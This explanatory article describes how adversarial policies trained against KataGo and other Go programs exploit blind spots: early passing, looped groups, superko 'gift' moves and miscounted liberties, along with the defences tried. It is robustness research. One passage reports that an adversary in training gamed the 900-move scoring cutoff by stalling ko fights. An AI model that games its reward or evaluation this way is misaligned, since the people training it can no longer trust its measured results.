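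With this defence and no search, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the pass adversary, and all 1,600 in a further evaluation. The defence hardly affects KataGo's strength in normal play. The defended version won 456 of 1,000 games against the undefended one when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits, a loss of about 30 Elo points.

The defence makes KataGo play on long after the game is decided, which is frustrating for a human opponent. It also makes KataGo lose stones in some sekis, where the right move is to pass. The defence covers only this one weakness, as the second adversary's success showed.

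All these results are for networks from 2022 or earlier. Wang and colleagues also tested a network from May 2023, but only against the adversary that captures looped groups, so those games don't show whether the 2023 network would still pass too early without search.

### Unusual komi and Japanese special cases

KataGo trains on some rule settings much less than others. In most games, it draws the komi from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 95 per cent of the values lie between 5 and 9. The network can learn to handle a komi of 50 only from the few games in which the komi varies more widely. It is probably less reliable at that komi, but this is inferred from the training data and has not been measured.

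Under Japanese rules, which use territory scoring, a player who adds a stone to their own territory loses a point, so capturing dead stones to prove that they are dead can lose points. KataGo's version of these rules therefore continues the game after the usual two passes, with two extra phases. The first changes the ko rules. The second also gives a player one point for every move, so that both sides can capture dead stones without losing points. The program can then score the board without the players having to agree.

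The ko rules change after the players pass because Japanese rules then judge each part of the board separately, without ko threats from elsewhere. The standard example is bent four in the corner, where the attacker can start a ko to capture a surrounded group. In ordinary play, the attacker can't win this ko if the defender has threats elsewhere that the attacker can never remove. *Special Ko Rules when Determining Life and Death After Passing* explains that the group is dead anyway under Japanese rules, so whether it survives can depend on the rule setting.

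Bill Spight reports in *Bad endgames by bots* that an older program, Leela 11, lost a won game because of this shape. KataGo's rules give the correct Japanese result if both sides play the extra phases perfectly, but that doesn't guarantee that its network plays them well.

KataGo's rules differ from the official Japanese rules in some rare positions. In a shape known as three points without capturing, KataGo's rules usually give one player three points. The modern Japanese rules treat the shape as a seki, in which that player can get only two. A network that plays for three points is therefore correct under the rules it learned, but would be making a mistake in a Japanese tournament.

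Wu also found a mistake in KataGo's rules, which he announced in December 2020 in a forum thread, *KataGo rules bug*. According to KataGo's rules page, an update around the start of 2021 fixed a mismatch with the Japanese rules in basic cases of double ko death, where a group's fate depends on two kos at once. Networks trained under the old rules may still misjudge these positions, even in a corrected version of the program. Those errors would come from training on games played under the wrong rule, rather than from a failure to generalise.

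## Ko fights and bans on repetition

In a ko fight, unlike in most Go positions, a player can't work out the right move from the stones on the board alone, because whether they may retake depends on the previous moves. Who wins usually depends on how many threats each side has elsewhere, and one extra threat in a distant corner can reverse the result. A club player can count the threats, but a network has to estimate the result from the pattern of stones.

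### Counting threats

Suppose Black has just captured in a ko. White may not retake at once and so must make the first threat. If each side has two threats, White threatens, Black answers, and White retakes. Black then threatens, White answers, and Black retakes. After both players use their second threat, Black holds the ko and White has no threats left, so Black wins the fight. If White had three threats to Black's two, White would retake once more and win, because Black would have no threats left. The player who must threaten first therefore needs more threats than the opponent to win.

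The threats also have to be big enough. If White's third threat would gain only 8 points, Black ignores it, wins the ko and comes out 12 points ahead, so White effectively had only two threats.

A network can count ko threats only by combining information from the whole board. Wang and colleagues list global pooling among KataGo's improvements on earlier programs. It summarises the whole board and makes the summary available at every point. This lets the network take distant threats into account but doesn't guarantee that it will count them correctly.

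### The same stones with different histories

The order of moves can decide who has to make the first threat. Wu, posting as lightvector, gives an example in *Katago's Inefficient Reversion*. Suppose either player can make a forcing move away from the ko, and the same two stones end up there whoever starts. If Black plays this exchange first and then captures the ko, White needs a threat somewhere else. If Black captures the ko first, White plays the exchange, Black answers, and White retakes the ko, so Black needs the first threat.

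The board just after Black's capture in the first order has the same stones as the board just after Black's answer in the second. It is White's turn in both, but White may retake only in the second. If each side has two threats left, Black wins the fight in the first order and loses it in the second.

KataGo's inputs include recent moves and marks on the moves that a ko or superko rule forbids, and both help it tell such positions apart. But the marks cover only the current turn, so the search has to find a ban that will take effect two moves later.

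### Loops that the basic rule allows

The basic rule, called simple ko, only stops a player from undoing the opponent's last capture, so longer loops remain possible. In a triple ko, three kos matter at once. Black takes the first, White takes the second and Black takes the third. White then retakes the first, Black the second and White the third, and after six moves the board is back where it started. Neither player has broken the simple ko rule, because each capture was in a different ko from the one before.

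A loop called "sending two, returning one" takes only three moves. Suppose Black has stones in the bottom left corner on A2, B1, B2, C2 and D2. White surrounds them with stones on A3, B3, C3, D3, E2 and F1, and also has a stone on D1. The points A1, C1 and E1 are empty. Black has one eye, at A1, and cannot make another even by moving first, so the group is dead.

Now White adds a stone on C1. The two white stones have one liberty, E1, and Black plays there to capture them. A white reply on D1 would capture the black stone on E1 and restore the exact position from before White played C1. White would have lost two stones and captured one.

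The stones are in the same position as before, but it is now Black's turn instead of White's. Whether that counts as a repetition depends on which superko rule is used. The web page *Superko in KGS Computer Go Tournaments* defines the three forms of superko in this table.

| Rule | A move may not recreate | White's recapture on D1 | Triple ko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ko | the position before the opponent's last move | legal | can continue forever |
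| Positional superko | any earlier position | illegal | the sixth capture is illegal |
| Situational superko | any earlier position with the same player to move | legal | the sixth capture is illegal |
| Natural situational superko | any earlier position that the same player created | legal | the sixth capture is illegal |

The American and New Zealand rules use situational superko, according to the British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules*, while Japanese players normally replay a game that falls into a long loop. The written Chinese rules contradict themselves. One section forbids any repetition of the board, but another lets the referee declare a draw or a replay after a triple ko. The online server KGS followed the first section and adopted positional superko. According to KataGo's rules page, Chinese tournaments normally use simple ko, and many also ban sending two, returning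 one.

KataGo trains under several of these rules. Its simple-ko setting needs extra conditions so that every game ends. If the same state occurs a third time with no pass in between, the game ends without a result, which handles triple ko. Sending two, returning one can include a pass, so this condition doesn't always cover it: the opponent may pass after the recapture before the cycle repeats. Normal play therefore also ends when a player passes in a state where that player has passed before.

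### How the search handles history

A search often reaches the same board through different orders of moves. The KataGo release notes for version 1.11.0 describe a search that merges these positions and examines them once. The gain ranged from nothing to nearly 100 Elo points, depending on the hardware and settings. But merging the two positions in Wu's example would be a mistake, because the search would give both the same value, although Black wins only one.

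If KataGo merged positions only when their whole histories matched, it would merge very little. Wu's solution uses a lower limit on the length of any loop. After a move, let S be the number of stones in the group that contains the new stone, and let E be the number of empty points in all the empty areas that touch this group. If the move is part of a loop of C turns, then

C ≥ S + E

Wu leaves the proof to the reader, but it is short. The new stone must come off the board before the loop closes, and its whole group comes off with it, so the players have to play on each of the group's S points during the loop. They also have to play on each of the E empty points. If one of these points stayed empty throughout, a stone next to it would always have a liberty and could never come off. So the players couldn't play on the neighboring empty points, and by the same argument the whole area would stay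 empty. The group would then always have a liberty, and nobody could capture it.

A simple ko capture has S = 1 and E = 1, so S + E equals the number of moves in its loop, which is two. In the corner example, S + E is 3 for each of the three moves. A typical opening move touches an empty area of hundreds of points, so it practically never belongs to a loop. KataGo finds the most recent move with S + E above 11 and discards the history before it. It merges two positions only if their boards and remaining histories match exactly.

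Wu conceded that the method is not strictly sound, because a very long loop could contain a move above the limit, but he knew of no position where this changed the best play. Robert Jasiek, who has written about ko theory, replied that the largest S + E in any loop he knew of was 8, though nobody had proved a larger one impossible.

### The gift attack

White had no reason to play C1 in the corner example. Where the recapture is legal, it restores the old position with Black to move, so the exchange has the same effect on the board as a pass. White also loses a point under territory scoring, having given up two prisoners for one. Under positional superko, the recapture is illegal, so White has to play elsewhere. Black then plays D1, and C1 becomes a second eye. The dead group lives, and nine points go from White to Black, a difference of 18 under area scoring. White could have avoided this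 by connecting on E1 or by leaving the corner alone.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained an adversary that gets KataGo to make this mistake. It played the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which had had a year of extra training against attacks on looped groups. The adversary won 91 per cent of its games when KataGo used 512 visits per move. The researchers estimate that this network becomes superhuman at 64. Training the adversary took 6 per cent of the computation used to train the network.

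To encourage exploration, the researchers started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary that had not yet learned to capture looped groups. They stopped each training game after 900 moves and scored the board as it stood, and for a while the adversary exploited this by dragging out ko fights until the limit. The researchers worried that it would have lost these games if play had continued. When they counted them as losses, the share of games that reached the limit fell from 59 to 22 per cent. It fell to zero after they made the penalty worse than the heaviest possible defeat.

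FAR AI's web page *Positional adversarial training* describes a game played by the finished adversary. KataGo, playing White, estimated its winning chances at 98 per cent by move 24. The adversary later placed stones inside KataGo's territory, where correct play would have captured them. At move 206, KataGo first offered two stones for capture, which did no serious harm, and it kept making such offers at the top and on the left. At move 263, the adversary made an eye at the top, so capturing two stones there would now let its group live. KataGo offered them at move 344. The adversary captured the two stones, superko prevented the recapture, and the group had its second eye at move 347. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

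The mistake is odd because KataGo had trained under superko, and its inputs mark the moves that superko forbids. The recapture is not yet marked at the moment of the gift, since it becomes illegal only after the opponent has captured. But a search only a few moves deep is enough to reveal the danger, because the inputs mark the recapture as illegal once the search tries the opponent's capture.

Tseng and colleagues call the gift strange and do not establish its cause. The network may have learned that such gifts are usually harmless, because some of the rules it trained under allow the recapture, and the resulting loop loses no points under area scoring. The earlier, less damaging gifts in the recorded game would fit this explanation but don't prove it. KataGo's rules page suggests that a network trained under simple ko should work unchanged in a program that bans the loop. This looks too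 optimistic, since even a network trained under superko mishandled the ban in the gift attack.

The adversary used 600 visits per move, slightly more than its victim, but it did not win merely by searching more. Without search, it and two other adversaries from the study won between 13 and 29 per cent of their games against victims with 512 visits.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, reproduced the attack by hand in March 2024 against the same network with one visit per move. He prepared three places for a gift. KataGo offered two stones at move 177, but he declined them because it also threatened to capture four of his. Later gifts at moves 193 and 215 each revived a dead group, and KataGo resigned soon afterwards.

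Pelrine also played solidly so that KataGo would have few ko threats. If KataGo makes a threat and the opponent answers it, the board has changed, so the recapture no longer repeats an earlier position. A player can therefore use ko threats to get around a superko ban, just as with an ordinary ko ban.

Pelrine's attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He could set up the shapes, but KataGo did not offer the stones. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the attack needs a delicate balance, because KataGo plays elsewhere if there are valuable moves there, and if there are none, it is more likely to search the local position long enough to detect the danger. The trained adversary achieves this balance at 512 visits, but its win rate falls sharply above 1,024.

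The adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits. But Wu found that older networks also misjudge the positions this adversary creates, which suggests that it had learned to steer only one particular network into them. After Wu added such positions to KataGo's training, the May 2024 network lost none of its 200 games against the same adversary at 512 visits. The team's next adversary started from one that already attacked looped groups and kept to that strategy, so it is unclear whether a newly trained gift attack would work.

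### Other evidence is thin

Apart from the gift attack, there is little evidence that superhuman programs misjudge ko specifically. Neither Tseng's team nor Wang's measured how often KataGo miscounts threats in an ordinary ko fight. Some of the adversaries that Tseng's team trained to attack looped groups built kos into their positions, but they won by capturing the looped group.

Wang and colleagues show a randomly chosen game between KataGo's 2022 network and their adversary that captures looped groups. During a ko fight between moves 248 and 272, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances jumped up and down before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates generally changed much more slowly.

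The ko changes hands with every capture, but if both sides play correctly, the expected winner should stay the same, and a player who has counted the threats knows the result from the start. Large swings in KataGo's estimates in both directions mean that some of them were badly wrong, unless both players kept blundering. The ko may not have caused the errors, because KataGo also misjudges looped groups when there is no ko.

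Some older programs failed to cope with the server's ban on repetition, a cruder problem than misjudging who will win a ko fight. In computer tournaments on KGS between 2005 and 2017, positional superko stopped a program from playing its chosen move in eleven recorded games. The program then resigned or ran out of time, in four cases from a winning position. Most of these games involved "sending two, returning one", where situational superko would have allowed the move.

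## Capturing races and seki

A capturing race is one of the few situations in Go that a player can settle by counting instead of reading out the moves. According to *A Classification of Semeai with Approach Moves* (Wolf, 2016), this works because the best moves for the two sides lie on different points, so a player can count them separately. A person who knows the method gets the right answer for groups of any size. A program without a counting routine has to search for the answer or estimate it from the pattern of stones, and both methods can fail.

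### How to count a race

An outside liberty touches only one of the two groups, and a shared liberty touches both. If there are no shared liberties and no eyes, each player needs as many moves as the other group has liberties to capture it. Suppose Black's group has four liberties, White's has three, and White moves first. White's third move puts Black in atari, but Black's third move then captures White's group. A lead of one liberty therefore wins the race whoever starts.

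Shared liberties make capture harder, because a player who fills one also takes a liberty from his own group. Suppose two opposing groups each have three outside liberties and share two more. Black starts, and after three moves each, only the shared liberties remain. Neither player can safely fill one, so the race ends in seki.

One extra outside liberty may not be enough to avoid the seki. Let L be the number of outside liberties of the group that has more, l the number for the other group, and S the number of shared liberties, with S at least 2. The side with more needs l + S moves to capture, because it has to fill every shared liberty itself. Its opponent needs only L + 1 moves, because by then the attacker's own stones have filled all but one of the shared liberties. So the side with more outside liberties can capture if

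L ≥ l + S − 1 when it moves first, or L ≥ l + S when it moves second.

When Black has four outside liberties, White has three, and the two groups share two, Black captures White's group if he moves first. If White moves first, the result is seki.

An eye changes the count again. A stone played inside a one-point eye has no liberties, so the opponent can play there only as the move that captures the group. Suppose Black has a one-point eye and one outside liberty, White has three outside liberties and no eye, and they share two more. White has five liberties to Black's four and moves first, but loses. He has to fill Black's outside liberty, both shared liberties and then the eye, which takes four moves. Black needs only three moves, because White's own stones fill the shared liberties.

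| Black's own liberties | White's own liberties | Shared | Black moves first | White moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 outside | 3 outside | 0 | Black captures | Black captures |
| 3 outside | 3 outside | 2 | seki | seki |
| 4 outside | 3 outside | 2 | Black captures | seki |
| 1 outside and a one-point eye | 3 outside | 2 | Black captures | Black captures |

A large eye provides more liberties than it has points. To attack a four-point eye, the opponent first fills three of the points. The owner captures those three stones with one move and is left with a three-point eye, which takes another three moves to fill. The opponent has made six moves and the owner one, so the eye counts as five liberties. Wolf's formula for an empty eye of Z points, with Z at least 2, is (Z − 1)(Z − 2)/2 + 2. This gives eight liberties for five points and twelve for six.

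Some liberties also take more than one move to fill, because a stone played there immediately would be captured. The attacker must first play preparatory moves, called approach moves. Wolf describes a race in which the need for approach moves reverses the usual advice to fill outside liberties first. White has one outside liberty, which needs three approach moves. Black has three ordinary outside liberties, the groups share two more, and it is Black's turn. If Black starts with the outside liberty, he gets only a seki. If he fills the two shared liberties first, his third move can capture White on the outside liberty without any approach moves, because White's stones come off the board before they can capture the stone he plays there. Wolf knew of no earlier description of this case.

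Players have passed on counting methods for centuries, and Karl-Friedrich Lenz published a general formula in 1982. Martin Müller's *Race to Capture* (1999) began to turn these methods into a formal theory and derived an algorithm for the basic kinds of race. Müller tested the algorithm successfully against the top Go programs of the time. Wolf's formulas, however, assume that there is no ko, that nothing else interferes with filling the liberties, and that capturing one of the two groups settles the fight. Many races in real games break at least one of these assumptions, so a program still needs search.

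### Why random play-outs failed

Monte Carlo programs, which judged positions by playing random games called play-outs, dominated computer Go for about a decade before AlphaGo. According to Plaat, MoGo and Crazy Stone were among the first to combine play-outs with tree search.

Random moves make a certain win look only likely. In the race with four liberties against three, Black always wins with correct play. As a rough model of random play, suppose that each move that fills a liberty is equally likely to come from either player. Black wins if he fills three liberties before White fills four, which happens in 42 of the 64 possible sequences of six moves, or about 66 per cent. Seki is even harder to judge with random moves, because a player who keeps making them will eventually fill a shared liberty and lose the group.

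Graf, Schaefers and Platzner write in *On Semeai Detection in Monte-Carlo Go* that difficulty with capturing races is a frequently mentioned limitation of Monte-Carlo Go programs, especially when several races are open at once. They attribute it to the long lines of correct play that some races require. To address this, they added a method that detects and analyses races during the search.

In *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* (2013), Huang and Müller tested how well ten leading programs handled seki. They used 33 positions on a 9×9 board, each of which White could win with a correct move, sometimes a pass, and varied the number of play-outs per move from 1,000 to 128,000.

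Fuego, whose play-outs contained no special knowledge of seki, failed about half of the 33 positions. Zen and Steenvreter, whose play-outs contained a lot of Go knowledge, each solved all 33 at their best setting. GNU Go, an older program that relied largely on hand-written knowledge, solved 29. Extra play-outs helped most programs only slightly, although Aya improved from 27 to 32. If nearly every play-out destroys the seki, adding more mostly repeats the same mistake. The test counted only the chosen move, so a program could get a position right without judging the seki correctly.

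A second test measured the programs' estimates of Black's winning chances in 15 positions. In each, White had two groups that a competent player could easily keep alive, so the correct estimate was zero. If play-outs get each group right 60 per cent of the time and the two fights are independent, White keeps both groups in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of play-outs. Most of the programs that reported their estimates gave Black more than a 50 per cent chance in over half of the positions. Fuego never gave Black less than 30 per cent, even with 128,000 play-outs. When Huang and Müller made one of the groups completely secure, search could often resolve the other.

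The test came from a game that a Fuego prototype lost to the professional Ping-Chiang Chou in 2010. Chou had two such groups and considered the game decided at move 12, but Fuego's estimate of the winning chances stayed near 50 per cent for another thirty moves.

Zen did best on the two-group test, but the specialised knowledge in its play-outs did not make it as strong as professionals. Müller (2015) recalled in a talk that professionals beat it 6–0 on a 9×9 board in 2012, because they could search the critical lines more deeply. Huang and Müller did not build a matching test set of capturing races, so their figures for seki and for groups that need two eyes are only indirect evidence about races.

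### Networks and very large groups

When a program uses a value output instead of play-outs, its evaluation of a race no longer depends on random moves coming in the right order, and it can evaluate a seki without playing moves that break it up. But the network still has no routine for counting liberties. It has to learn from examples how many liberties matter in each kind of race, and apply that to groups of any size and shape.

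Wang and colleagues, drawing on discussions with Wu, report that Go programs occasionally misjudge groups that can be captured on the next move or the one after. The known examples involved very large groups in slightly unusual positions that an intermediate player would easily have judged correctly. These failures therefore meet the test for a generalisation gap, but Wang and colleagues give no figures for how often they occur.

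One possible cause is that information about a distant liberty doesn't reach the rest of the group. In the design Wu describes, information can travel two points in the first layer and two more in each block of layers. That makes 14 points in a 6-block network, which is less than the width of the board, and 82 in a 40-block network. KataGo's global pooling also reaches every point, but the summary it provides doesn't count the liberties of a particular group.

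Distance alone is therefore unlikely to explain mistakes by the largest networks. The network also has to count each liberty only once. An empty point that touches three stones of the same group is one liberty, but a network that adds up the empty points next to each stone would count it three times. Wu suspects that a group that forms a loop causes similar double counting.

To help its networks judge liberties, KataGo gives them hand-made inputs that mark groups with one, two or three liberties, the most urgent cases. Wang and colleagues say only that these inputs mitigate the problem. The early games of their second adversary suggest that KataGo's early networks, which had these inputs, still misjudged liberties in a variety of positions when they played without search.

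### Capturing a large group that runs out of liberties

The second adversary trained for 545 million steps against a KataGo that could not pass early. It eventually specialised in looped groups, but at around 220 million steps it was using a different attack. A Go expert on Wang's team traced this development from a small sample, reviewing five random games against each of four victims at regular intervals during training.

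The adversary first gives up most of the board, letting KataGo build a very large group with few liberties. It sets up many kos around the group and leaves many single stones in atari. Capturing these stones would often save the group, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the group is nearly out of liberties. KataGo's last mistake is often to fill one of the group's two remaining liberties to keep two parts connected. The adversary then fills the other and captures the whole group. Some of the captured groups form loops, but most do not.

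In one published game, KataGo, playing Black without search, needed to give up some stones at the bottom to secure its main group. It chose another move, which allowed White to capture its whole right side on the next turn. The players first exchanged a few moves on the left, and KataGo missed several more chances to escape before White made the capture.

The liberty inputs do not prevent this mistake, even though they mark groups with two liberties. Suppose two black groups share their only two liberties, P and Q. If Black connects the groups by playing at P, the combined group has only Q left and White can capture it. Before the move, the inputs correctly show two liberties. They show the danger only in the position after the move, which a network without search never evaluates.

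This could explain why the attack fails against search. It won consistently against the 2022 network without search, and also against one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but won almost no games when the 2022 network used 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues give the related explanation that KataGo can usually save the group, or the important part of it, right up to the capture, so a short look ahead is enough to find the danger. The attacks that later succeeded against 4,096 visits generally left at least three moves between KataGo's last chance to save the group and the group's capture. The earlier attack was not tested at any setting between no search and 4,096 visits, so the tests don't show how little search is enough to stop it.

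Loose stones around the group may also make it look safer than it is, because capturing one would give the group a new liberty. A network that has learned to treat such captures as available might overestimate how long the group can survive. Wang and colleagues did not test this. They suspect that the many kos and stones in atari later became a drawback against victims with search, because the group's capture was often few enough moves away for the search to find it.

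All the networks attacked in these tests dated from 2022 or earlier. In December 2022 Wu added training positions that show the same looped group with different numbers of liberties. These positions might also improve KataGo's judgement of other large groups, but Wang and colleagues did not try the 220-million-step attack on the later networks.

### A seki in which KataGo was not allowed to pass

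The rule that stops KataGo from passing too early can make it destroy its own stones in a seki. The shared liberties lie outside KataGo's pass-alive territory, so the rule still requires KataGo to play there.

This happens in Wang and colleagues' example of a corner seki, where Black leads by 8.5 points and only needs to pass. With 128 visits, the ordinary 2022 network passes and wins. With the rule switched on, the same network, also with 128 visits, fills one of the two critical points and loses by 25.5 points.

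More search would not help KataGo pass here, because the rule removes passing from the list of moves after the search has finished, even if the search has found that passing is best. This is a fault in the hand-written rule and doesn't show that the network misunderstands seki. The ordinary version handled this position correctly, though one position is little evidence of how reliably it handles others.

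The researchers found the weakness by training another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights. It learned to set up similar sekis repeatedly and beat KataGo with the rule, but it lost to ordinary KataGo. The adversary that captures looped groups did not depend on this weakness. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, it won 95.7 per cent of its games against KataGo with the rule at 4,096 visits, slightly less than without the rule.

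## Groups that form a loop: the main life-and-death failure

The most damaging attack on KataGo is a capturing race that the program fails to treat as one. Wang and colleagues' second adversary gets KataGo to build a cyclic group, which is a connected group of stones that closes into a loop around other stones. The adversary then surrounds the group from outside and captures it.

Suppose White has a small group without two eyes inside Black's area, and Black has closed a loop of stones around it. As long as the loop can connect to Black's safe groups, the white stones inside are dead. If White then surrounds the loop from outside, the loop needs two eyes of its own. Without them, Black has to capture the stones inside, capture some of the stones outside or break through to a safe group before White fills the loop's liberties. The white stones inside are now in a capturing race with the loop.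 If they have a single eye of four points, it counts as five liberties, so capturing them can take Black many moves.

Players count the liberties of a loop as they would those of any other group, but a loop can make an apparently false eye real. If the stones around the eye connect the long way round the loop, the opponent cannot capture some of them without the rest. Some loops are therefore safer than they look, and a program that treated every loop as weak would also make mistakes.

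Large loops are rare in ordinary games. In a comment on the 2023 post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu estimated that fewer than one game in a thousand contains a large cyclic group that isn't already safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and is usually news in the Go world. Wang and colleagues learned of the weakness only after training the adversary that exploits it.

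### One game in stages

Wang and colleagues published a game with comments by the Go expert on their team. The adversary played White, and KataGo played Black with the strongest network of 2022, 1,600 visits per move and the rule against early passing.

White's opening moves were poor. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90 per cent, which was reasonable, since a strong human would also have had a large advantage in that position.

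At move 20, the adversary, playing White, began to build what the expert calls a "dead" square-four group in one quarter of the board, as it does consistently. The name usually refers to a group whose only eye is a two-by-two block of points, which its owner cannot turn into two eyes even by moving first, so players give such a group up. Elsewhere the adversary played on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to KataGo, playing Black. The expert suspects that this helped White later, because KataGo was already so strong in the centre that it could leave many white moves there unanswered.

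At move 74, White started using the dead stones as part of an encirclement. White took more than a hundred moves to surround Black's stones in the top left. During that time, KataGo built an isolated group that ran around the white stones and back towards itself.

KataGo's last chance to save the group came at move 189. A straightforward move would have done so, and Black would still have won by a huge margin. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that it could not prevent the capture. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black could not make up for the loss.

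Before move 189, a beginner would have seen a large black group that was almost surrounded by white stones, lacked two eyes and had one obvious way to safety. Black's lead was so large that even an unnecessary defensive move would not have endangered it.

### How often it works

The adversary was trained with 14 per cent of the computation used to train its victim. It relied mainly on loops from about 270 million training steps onwards, but struggled against opponents that used search until nearly 500 million. Wang and colleagues then gave the finished adversary 600 visits per move and tested it against the network with and without the rule against early passing.

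| KataGo, 2022 network | Adversary's wins, no search | Adversary's wins, 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 1,000 of 1,000 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| With the rule against early passing | 1,048 of 1,048 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |

The two versions did about equally badly, so the attack does not depend on the added rule. The adversary still won most of its games when KataGo used a million visits or more. KataGo's developers have since trained it on loops, but Tseng and colleagues found that newly trained adversaries could still capture loops built by the May 2024 network.

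The adversary tends to win or lose by a lot. *Adversarial policies in Go* shows ten games the adversary played against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It won eight, by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to get KataGo to build the loop, so it has almost nothing left if the loop escapes capture.

The attack also needs space. The adversary set up loops only on boards of 12×12 or larger, and it beat KataGo with 8,192 visits only on those sizes.

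Outside this one plan, the adversary plays like a novice. Wang and colleagues put it on the Go server KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a weak beginner's level. It was at a disadvantage there because its search modelled every human opponent as KataGo. Simple tricks do not explain its success against KataGo, since scripts that played at random, along the edge or in a spiral had no real success against the version with the passing rule, even when that version did not search.

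The games the adversary lost are weak evidence that KataGo can defend a loop. The expert reviewed ten of these defeats at 1,600 visits, and in all ten KataGo had built a loop or a loop with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the group immediately or on its next turn but made a mistake. Some of these mistakes happened because the adversary modeled KataGo as playing without search, and so expected it to leave the group undefended for another turn. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. KataGo may have made those moves to save the loop, but players also make such moves to finish off a won game.

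### What KataGo's estimates look like

In a typical loss, KataGo's value output gives it more than a 99 per cent chance of winning for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues measured this error over many games as −log q, where q is the probability that the program gave to the actual result. With natural logarithms, an estimate of 50 per cent gives an error of 0.69 whoever wins. If the program puts its chance of winning at 99 per cent and loses, q is 0.01 and the error is 4.6. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's error was far above its self-play level for most of the game. It came close to that level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end, when the fate of the loop was usually clear.

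KataGo's liberty inputs may partly explain why the change comes so late. Once the loop is down to three liberties, the inputs supply the number and the network no longer has to calculate it. By then, the group often can't be saved. Nobody has tested whether these inputs cause the collapse, but an error in counting larger numbers of liberties would produce this pattern.

### Other programs have the same weakness

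Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without further training, against two independently trained programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo with 128 visits, which is roughly the point at which KataGo becomes stronger than the best humans.

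With so few wins, the true rates could be anywhere from about 3 to 12 per cent for Leela Zero and about 1 to 8 per cent for ELF. Even the low end is striking for a novice-level opponent. In the discussion under the 2023 post, a member of Wang's team calculated that a player who won 3.5 per cent of games against the top-ranked human would be among the 250 best players in the world.

These low win rates are not evidence that the other programs evaluate loops more accurately. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it repeatedly mispredicted the other programs' moves. Leela Zero and ELF may also tend to play moves that happen to make a loop harder to set up.

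Test positions avoid this problem because the loop is already on the board. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another reconstruction of AlphaZero, on such positions and reported that all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. A video by a Chinese Go player shows FineArt and Golaxy, two strong Chinese programs, making the same mistake. Human players have since beaten FineArt, Leela Zero, ELF and Sai by copying the attack. The evidence for MiniGo and Golaxy is weaker, since a program that misjudges a finished loop might still avoid building one.

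All these programs learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. The two closed Chinese programs probably use convolutional networks, and the others all do. The shared failure therefore suggests that the cause is something the programs have in common, but we can't tell from it whether the network's design or its training is responsible.

### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu's explanation starts from the design of a convolutional network, in which information crosses the board one step at a time. He compares this to a game of telephone.

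He suggests that the network learns to pass liberty counts along connected stones. Suppose a stone receives a running count of three liberties from the east and has one liberty of its own to the north. It passes a count of four to the west. Another count travels the other way. At each stone, the network can then find the whole group's total by adding that stone's own liberties to the two counts it has received.

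For stones in a row, this can be written as

r(i, k+1) = ℓ(i+1) + r(i+1, k), with r(i, 0) = 0

Here r(i, k) is the count that stone i has received from its right after k steps, and ℓ(i) is the number of liberties next to stone i. The last stone in the row has no neighbour on its right and always receives zero, so the counts stop growing once they have passed along the whole row. The method also works for a tree, which is a group whose branches never rejoin.

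A loop has no last stone. In an invented example, 24 black stones form a closed loop with six liberties, one next to every fourth stone. If a white stone replaces a black stone that touches no liberty, the group becomes a row with the same six liberties. The table shows the total that would be computed from both directions at the stone directly opposite the gap.

| Steps | Row of 23 stones | Closed loop of 24 stones |
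|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 24 | 6 | 12 |
| 48 | 6 | 24 |
| 72 | 6 | 36 |

After 12 steps, the two messages have together covered the whole loop, and the liberty count is correct. They then continue around the loop, so the same liberties are counted again. In the 40-block network, information can travel up to 82 points, more than three times around this loop.

Suppose the white stones in the race also have six liberties, and the two groups share none. Whoever moves first wins, so Black has to act at once. A program that counts 24 or 36 liberties for Black would treat it as safe to play elsewhere for many turns. These numbers are only illustrative, because the real network learns each layer separately and may not add up liberties this neatly.

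To count correctly, the network would need to track which liberties it had already counted. Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when they write a procedure that follows connections and forget to record where it has been. The faulty version is shorter, needs less memory and works on any structure without loops. A network gains little from learning the better method if the simple one is right in more than 99.9 per cent of games.

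Small loops, such as the ring of stones around a one-point eye, should not cause the problem. A few network layers can cover the whole shape, and such rings appear in almost every game.

Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that this account, or at least the combination of a convolutional network and too few examples, was broadly right. He said he had no direct evidence for the counting procedure itself.

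### What happens when the loop is broken

If the theory is right, opening the loop should fix the error even if nothing else important changes. Wu tested this by editing positions that KataGo had misjudged, and in many of them the error disappeared once the black stones no longer formed a closed loop.

Opening a loop would normally let the white stones inside escape, which would change the fight. Wu avoided this with a crosscut, in which two black and two white stones sit on opposite diagonals of a small square. Neither color connects there, so the loop is open but the group inside remains trapped. KataGo judged these positions correctly, whether most of the surrounding group's liberties lay outside or were shared with the group inside.

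The 2023 post had expressed doubt that double counting fully explains the failure, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his theory. KataGo handles inside liberties unless there is a large loop, so the loop must be causing the failure. His edited positions also make it unlikely that KataGo simply overrates any group that surrounds another.

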